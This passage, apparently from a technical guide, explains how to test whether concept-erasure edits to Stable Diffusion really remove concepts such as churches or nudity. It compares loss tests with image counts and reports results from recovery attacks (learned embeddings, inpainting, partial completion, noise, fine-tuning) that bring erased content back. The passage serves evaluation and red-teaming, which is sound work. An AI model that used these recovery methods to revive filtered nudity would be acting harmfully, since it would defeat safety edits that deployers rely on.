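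The photograph can also act as its own control. The denoising loss is a sum over the 64 × 64 positions of the latent, so the tester can map where it rose. A rise concentrated on the steeple and the arched windows suggests that the edit changed something about churches, while a rise spread over the sky suggests general damage. Each position's prediction depends on the whole picture, so the map is only a guide. The tester can also score a copy with the steeple and cross painted out and compare it with the original, but traces of the retouching may raise the loss by themselves.

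### When nobody can retrain the model

Retraining Stable Diffusion for each concept would cost far too much. For nudity, the existing filtered version 2.0 could serve as an imperfect reference, since it still generates some nudity. It also differs from v1.4 in its text encoder and training, so a difference in loss between the two may not come from the filter.

Without a retrained model, a tester can still measure how the edit changed the score on churches. The base model gives the score before the edit, and the controls show how much of the change is specific to churches. If the church-specific change is close to zero with a small margin of error, the edit has left intact whatever the test measures about churches. A clear church-specific rise shows that the edit changed how the model handles pictures of churches. But the tester can't calculate how far the edit moved the score toward that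 of a model trained without churches, or tell whether it went past it.

The first of these claims has a weakness. If the denoising loss on church photographs depended entirely on stone and sky, it wouldn't change even if the model lost all knowledge of churches. The tester therefore needs at least one case where the right answer is known, to check that the test would detect such a change.

Fine-tuning can produce a reference model with a reasonable amount of compute. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all 60 styles of UnlearnCanvas, then trained 16 reference models from the same starting point, each without one style. Each took less than three hours. Unlike a model retrained from scratch without the style, these models missed only the 400 fine-tuning pictures in that style, and Stable Diffusion had very likely seen cubism and crayon drawings already.

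An invented concept avoids that problem. The tester could design a fictional type of building, fine-tune v1.4 on a few hundred pictures of it mixed with ordinary photographs, and then erase it with ESD-u. A copy of v1.4 fine-tuned for just as long on only the ordinary photographs is a true reference, because its training never included the building. If the loss on pictures of the building is no higher for that copy than for the model that learned the building, the test is too insensitive to support any claim about churches. If it is higher, the tester knows roughly how large a rise to expect when a concept is really absent. The rise may not be exactly the same for churches, because a network may store something learned in a few thousand steps differently from something that appeared throughout its training.

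Relearning tests need a reference for the same reason. Mandal and Gottwald mention that models edited with ESD were particularly resistant to relearning, but they didn't report a comparison with a retrained model on ImageNet because retraining a diffusion transformer there took too much compute. The comparison matters because their results on handwritten digits show that resistance to relearning can also be a sign of damage.

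## Checking the result against what the model generates

An edit can nearly stop a model from generating churches while barely raising its denoising loss on church photographs, even when the loss is measured with the prompt "a picture of a church". For example, the edited model might produce 12 churches in 1,500 images generated with that prompt, where the base model produced 1,200.

### Why likelihood and samples can disagree

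Let $S$ again be the set of all images that show a church. The log-likelihood of a church photograph $x$ has two parts:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log P_\theta(S) + \log p_\theta(x\mid S)$$

The first part is the log of the concept probability, which depends only on how often the model produces a church of any kind. The second is the log-likelihood of this particular photograph among the churches the model generates. Counting churches in generated images estimates only the first part, while a test on photographs measures the sum of the two.

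If an edit makes churches 100 times rarer but leaves the mix of churches as it was, only the first part changes, by $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats. If the ELBO falls by the same amount, the loss per dimension rises by about 0.00005, for example from 0.15000 to 0.15005. With the variation between photographs assumed in the earlier worked example, a tester would need more than 50,000 photographs in each set to detect this, whereas a drop from 1,200 generated churches to 12 is obvious without any statistics.

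Theis, van den Oord and Bethge made the general argument in 2016, in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*. Take a good model $p$ and a useless model $q$ that outputs noise, and combine them so that 99% of samples come from $q$. For any image,

$$\log\bigl[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\bigr] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100$$

The combined model therefore scores at most 4.6 nats below the good one, even though 99% of its samples are noise. This gap is negligible for a large image because log-likelihood grows with the number of dimensions while the gap does not. An edited model that draws 99 meadows for every church is the same kind of mixture, with meadows in place of noise.

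They also described the opposite case, in which a model stores its training images and returns them almost unchanged. Such a model produces convincing samples but assigns new images a very low likelihood. An edit could have a similar effect by narrowing the churches the model generates to a few kinds, so a fall of 98 nats, as in the earlier example, can't be read as a fall in concept probability.

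A small error can lower the log-likelihood by that many nats. Suppose that each number in the latent follows a normal distribution given the rest of the picture, and that the edit makes the model overestimate its standard deviation by 8%. The average drop is $\ln 1.08 + \tfrac{1}{2(1.08)^2} - \tfrac12 = 0.0056$ nats per number, or about 92 nats for the whole latent. The model would still generate churches just as often, though they might be a little grainier. Control photographs cancel this drop only if the edit affects them to the same extent.

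The two kinds of test also work over different ranges. If none of 1,500 images shows a church, the true rate is probably below 0.25%. For a base model that nearly always produced churches on request, that means a fall of at least 6 nats, but the count can't distinguish a fall of 10 nats from one of 1,000. A loss test on a few hundred photographs can detect only falls of several dozen nats or more.

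With the empty prompt, testing on photographs is more practical than generating images. If the base model produces one church per 1,000 images without a prompt, 1,500 images would contain only one or two churches. Measuring even a tenfold fall from that level would require tens of thousands of images from each model.

### The same network with a different sampler

Guidance is another reason the denoising losses and the generated images can disagree, because it changes which images the sampler produces without changing the network or its losses. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), for example, uses guidance and leaves the weights unchanged.

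In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) generated images with several erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and checked them with NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. The table compares four explicit prompts, used for 1,500 images per model, with 931 non-explicit prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

| Model | Explicit prompts | I2P prompts |
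|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | 88.2% | 19.7% |
| SLD | 85.5% | 14.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| RECE | 1.4% | 1.4% |

SLD reduced nudity on the I2P prompts by more than a quarter without changing any of the network's density scores, but it made almost no difference on explicit prompts. Its nudity rates on the two sets of prompts differ by a factor of 6. Most of that difference probably comes from the prompts themselves, because the unedited model's rates differ by a factor of 4.5 and ESD's by a factor of 5. Zhu instead attributes it to guidance that works mainly near the prompts its designers tuned it for, and describes the methods that edit weights as stable.

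Randomness in the sampler can also matter. When Lu and colleagues switched from the deterministic DDIM sampler to its random version, a classifier found the erased concept in 18.3% of images from UCE models (compared with 4.4% for ordinary prompts), 20.6% from ESD-x models (3.6%) and 13.8% from ESD-u models (1.0%). If both sets of figures count single images rather than the best of several, the classifier found the concept at least four times as often without any change to the weights.

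### Giving the erased model some help

Lu and colleagues used several tests to find out whether a concept returns when the model receives more than an ordinary prompt.

- For learned embeddings, they kept the network fixed and trained a new word vector on 100 images of the concept, a technique called textual inversion.
- For inpainting, they blanked out a square in the middle of a concept image and had the edited model fill it in.
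- For completion, a version of the partial diffusion test described earlier, the edited model took over from the base model after 5 or 10 of 50 steps.
- For added noise, they put extra randomness into each sampling step, tried 24 settings per prompt and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The figures come from the paper's preprint.

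| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embeddings | Inpainting | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
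| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| Unedited v1.4 | Not given | Not given | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | Not given |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful and differ by less than five percentage points. With learned embeddings, they differ widely. UCE goes from 4.4% to 71.2%, so its network can still produce most of the concepts when given a different embedding for them. Gradient ascent stays at 0.6%, and the damage it does to other subjects, described earlier, is not severe enough to explain such a low figure.

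Gradient ascent is not completely resistant, since the prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk raised its rate to 6.5%. The same search reached only 7.2% on RECE, where learned embeddings reached 58.2%. A tester who ran only the prompt search would have judged the two methods about equally resistant.

Running the base model for five more steps before the edited model takes over multiplies the odds that the concept appears by about 8 for STEREO, compared with 1.2 to 3 for the other methods. STEREO's training may therefore have disrupted mainly the early steps, which settle the composition, and left more of the model's ability to finish a picture intact.

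The handover happens while the image is still mostly noise. With Stable Diffusion v1's noise schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.12 after 5 of 50 steps and 0.19 after 10. This is not enough to make every model generate the concept, since the model erased with gradient ascent did so in only 1.1% and 3.2% of cases. A better control would be an undamaged model that never learned the concept.

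The inpainting column is much less informative than it looks. The blank square covered 225 × 225 pixels of a 512 × 512 image, so about 81% of the original stayed visible. The classifier classified the whole image, and the visible part alone may have been enough to identify a church. That would explain why every method scores between 61.7% and 69.1%.

Lu and colleagues also measured CLIP similarity inside the square alone, which avoids this problem and changes the order of the methods. ESD-u has higher accuracy than gradient ascent on the full image but lower CLIP similarity inside the square (23.9 against 24.8). The unedited model scores 29.5. To interpret the accuracies, we would also need the classifier's score on images with the square left blank.

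Keeping the best of 24 images inflates the results for added noise. If a UCE model produced the concept in 4.4% of images and the 24 attempts were independent, there would be a 66% chance that at least one showed it. The measured 21.9% can be lower because the real attempts are not independent and some concepts are easier than others, but it doesn't show that the added noise helped. A fairer comparison would also pick the best of 24 images generated without the added noise.

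The paper also sketches a proof that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero. This guarantee is very weak, because a sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step has some chance of reaching any region of the latent space, even with an untrained network.

Lu and colleagues also examined what replaces the erased concept by applying each edit at increasing strengths and tracking the generated images in CLIP's representation. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement, while ESD produced more varied images. This fits their distinction between destruction and avoidance, since destruction leaves the guidance intact. They acknowledge that avoidance can also give a consistent replacement, and Selective Amnesia, which substitutes middle-aged men, is a clear example.

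### Help that brings the concept with it

All of these recovery tests supply some information about the concept. The sparse-autoencoder audit by Shi and colleagues also does this, by adding values from the original model. It restored cats in 76% of images from the UCE model and 74% from the ESD-x model, but only 10% from the ESD-u model. For fire hydrants, the rates were 92% for UCE, 69% for ESD-x and 18% for ESD-u.

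Learned embeddings also recovered less from ESD-u than from the other two methods, though not for every object. Bicycles came back in every image for all three methods, and trucks came back more often with ESD-u (79%) than with UCE (62%).

Shi and colleagues point out that a failure to restore a concept applies only to the direction and strength they tested.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that, with access to the model's weights, learned embeddings or inverted latents bring erased concepts back in more than 90% of cases under some conditions. For inverted latents, this rate is weak evidence of how probable the concept is under the model, because the latent itself can contain much of the picture.

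### Measuring the smallest push

Lu and colleagues test models with classifier guidance, using the gradient of a small classifier to shift the latent towards the concept at each step. They report that this revealed traces of concepts in models where other tests had found none.

With a perfect classifier and the right strength, steering would make any model that had some chance of producing a church produce one every time. The result would be the model's original distribution restricted to churches. We can therefore tell how rare churches were from the amount of steering, but not from its success alone. Zhu's method, least-action auditing, tries to measure that amount.

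Let $E$ be the event that the finished image shows the concept. Zhu defines the barrier to the concept as

$$\mathcal{B}(E) = -\log P(E)$$

so an event with a probability of 1 in 100 has a barrier of 4.6 nats. To connect this to steering, let $\mathbb{P}$ be the distribution of all the paths that the random sampler can take, and $\mathbb{Q}^*$ the distribution of only those that end in a church. On these paths, $\mathbb{Q}^*$ is $\mathbb{P}$ divided by $P(E)$, which gives

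$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbb{Q}^*\,\Vert\,\mathbb{P}) = \log\frac{1}{P(E)} = \mathcal{B}(E)$$

We can add a push $u_t$ to the sampler at each moment. By a standard result on random processes, the divergence between the pushed and the original paths then equals the average of $\tfrac12\int\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt$, the energy of the push. The least energy that guarantees the sampler generates a church is therefore exactly $-\log P(E)$.

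The practical version replaces this ideal with an optimisation:

$$\Delta S = \min_u\Bigl[\tfrac12\sum_t \lVert u_t\rVert^2\,\Delta t + \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ \tau - h(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $h(x)$ is a detector's score for the finished image, $\tau$ is the score needed for success, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for scoring below $\tau$. Zhu's main measure requires both CLIP and DINOv2 to detect the concept, because optimising against one detector can produce an image in which that detector wrongly finds the concept. The sampler is deterministic and takes 20 steps.

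For 18 pairs of a concept and an erasure method, Zhu compared the barriers with the share of 1,500 generated images in which other detectors found the concept. The concepts were nudity and five kinds of object. Higher barriers went with lower shares (Spearman rank correlation −0.76). The table gives some of the results, with the barrier each share would imply if both sets of detectors had the same standard.

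| Concept and method | Estimated barrier (nats) | Images with the concept | $-\ln$ of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.8 |
| Nudity, ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| Nudity, RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.3 |
| Church, UCE | 75.9 | 85.9% | 0.2 |
| Church, RECE | 279.4 | 7.0% | 2.7 |
| Gas pump, UCE | 286 | 26% | 1.3 |

The barriers put the three nudity methods and the two church methods in the right order, but they are far off as estimates of probability. A true barrier of 224.5 nats would mean a probability of about 1 in $10^{97}$, whereas RECE produced nudity in 1.4% of images. Barriers also can't be compared between concepts, since ESD for nudity and UCE for churches have almost the same barrier and very different outcomes.

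Gas pumps erased with UCE are the clearest outlier. They have the highest barrier in the table, but gas pumps appear in a quarter of the images. Zhu attributes this to an optimisation that stopped too early. With 2.5 times as many rounds, the barrier fell from 286 to 152. Other barriers fell by a similar proportion with more rounds, and repeated runs differed by 8 to 38 nats. Zhu therefore claims only that the ranking is valid.

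Within each concept, the method with the higher barrier had the lower share in all 18 comparisons. Eleven of these involve SLD, which is an easy case because its barrier is near zero and it often leaves the concept in place. The other seven are better evidence, and Zhu's permutation test gives a p-value of 0.011 for them.

A much simpler measure, the distance between the edited and original cross-attention weights, did almost as well. It predicted the order correctly in 18 of 19 comparisons on concepts held out from the fit, while the barrier got 18 of 18. But the barrier doesn't require the original weights, and it also works for SLD.

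Further edits by Zhu provide a test on the same models before and after a change. An edit aimed at the remaining nudity in the UCE model reduced it from 16.2% to zero in 1,500 images, and the barrier rose from about 0 to 245. For churches erased with RECE, a similar edit reduced the share from 7.1% to 2.1% while the barrier rose from 236 to 291. (The table's 279.4 for that model comes from another run.)

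Zhu takes a high barrier to mean that the concept has been removed from the network's predictions in general. The setup doesn't support this, because it uses the concept's own prompt and a guidance scale of 7.5. An edit like ESD that reverses the effect of the word "church" would raise the barrier under that prompt even if the unconditional prediction hadn't changed.

RECE, for example, has high barriers in Zhu's experiments, but Lu and colleagues recovered concepts from it with learned embeddings 58.2% of the time. Zhu recognises this kind of mismatch and recommends using both tests. Solving for the barrier with the empty prompt would test more directly whether the concept was destroyed.

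For churches erased with RECE, nearly all of the push occurred in the first half of sampling, when noise is heaviest. Removing that half of the push reduced its energy from 173 to 5. If the edit mainly affects these noise levels, a loss test that averages over all levels could hide its effect.

The study is a single-author preprint, so its rankings need independent replication. The exact relation between energy and probability is well established, but the evidence that the practical estimate follows it in Stable Diffusion comes mainly from these 18 pairs. Zhu also proposes using the push to estimate very small probabilities by sampling, which worked well on a two-dimensional toy model where the true probabilities were known.

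### What counts as a church

The percentages in this section depend heavily on the detector. On the same images from Zhu's unedited model, NudeNet found nudity in 88.2% and a second classifier found it in 44.3%. For UCE, the second classifier found more than NudeNet, 20.2% compared with 16.4%. The order of the methods was the same under both classifiers.

Results for the same method also vary between studies. Zhu found churches in 85.9% of images after erasure with UCE, while *Erased or Dormant?* reports 25.0%. Zhu uses a lenient rule that counts an image if "church" is among the classifier's top five predictions, and the two studies may also have used different UCE settings. A concept probability therefore means little without the detector, its threshold and the base model's rate under the same rule.

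### Recovery by light fine-tuning

A third kind of evidence comes from briefly retraining the edited model. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang took models from which ESD or UCE had erased one of ten object classes and fine-tuned them to produce it again. One method reverses ESD's objective so that training strengthens the effect of the concept's name. The other uses DreamBooth, which personalises an image generator by tying a rare word to a small set of pictures. In a timing test on the cassette player class, both methods recovered the class in less than seven minutes on one graphics card.

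The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier assigned to the erased class.

| Model | Unedited v1.4 | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, average of ten classes | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 |
| ESD, church | 77.00 | 4.75 | 74.50 | 40.50 |
| UCE, average of ten classes | 74.88 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |
| UCE, church | 77.00 | 25.00 | 76.00 | 78.50 |

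(The text of the paper's first version gives 59.03% for UCE after reversed ESD, but the ten values in its table average 48.80%.)

Liu and Zhang conclude that the underlying representations remain largely intact. The results show that erasure with these methods is easy to undo, which matters to anyone who releases an edited model's weights. They are much weaker evidence of what the model had retained, because there is no comparison with a model that had never learned the concept before receiving the same training.

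The reversed ESD results also raise the question of which model supplies the training target. If ESD had exactly reversed the word's effect, strengthening that effect in the edited model would push it even further from churches. If the unedited model supplies the target, fine-tuning copies that model's knowledge of churches into the edited one. The paper is unclear, because its formula for the target doesn't use the symbol for the edited weights, but its text refers to signals within the erased models.

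DreamBooth results depend on the training settings as well as on what the model retained. After UCE erased golf balls, the model still produced them in 68.5% of images, and DreamBooth training on golf balls reduced this to 15.0%. This drop doesn't show that the model knew less about golf balls than a model whose score rose.

*M-ErasureBench* cites work by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few samples also revived erased concepts. A tester could make the missing comparison with the invented building from the previous section, by counting the steps one copy of v1.4 needs to relearn the building after erasure and the steps another copy needs to learn it for the first time from the same pictures.

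### How to read agreement and disagreement

The table below combines a loss test with a generation test for churches. A "clear rise" means the loss with the empty prompt rose more on church photographs than on photographs of matched buildings, by more than measurement error. "Recovery tests" prompt the erased model with learned embeddings or have it complete partial images from the base model.

| Loss on church photographs | Generated images | Likely explanation | Useful next check |
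|---|---|---|---|
| No clear rise | The church prompt still produces churches | The erasure failed | Test other prompts to see whether it failed everywhere |
| No clear rise | No churches with the church prompt, but many in recovery tests | Avoidance | Give the same help to a model that never learned the concept |
| No clear rise | No churches in any test | The loss test missed a moderate fall in probability, or the recovery tests were too weak | Generate many thousands of images with the empty prompt |
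| Clear rise | No churches in any test, and other subjects look normal | Destruction is plausible, unless the method trained on the loss itself | Calculate the likelihood with the probability-flow equation |
| Clear rise | Many churches in recovery tests | The mix of churches changed, the bound became looser, or the help supplied the church | Compare the kinds of church that return with those in the photographs |
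| A similar rise on all photographs | Few recognisable pictures of any subject | General damage | Repeat both tests after a weaker edit |
| Identical to the base model | Fewer churches | The change is in the sampler, as with SLD | Generate again with the ordinary sampler |
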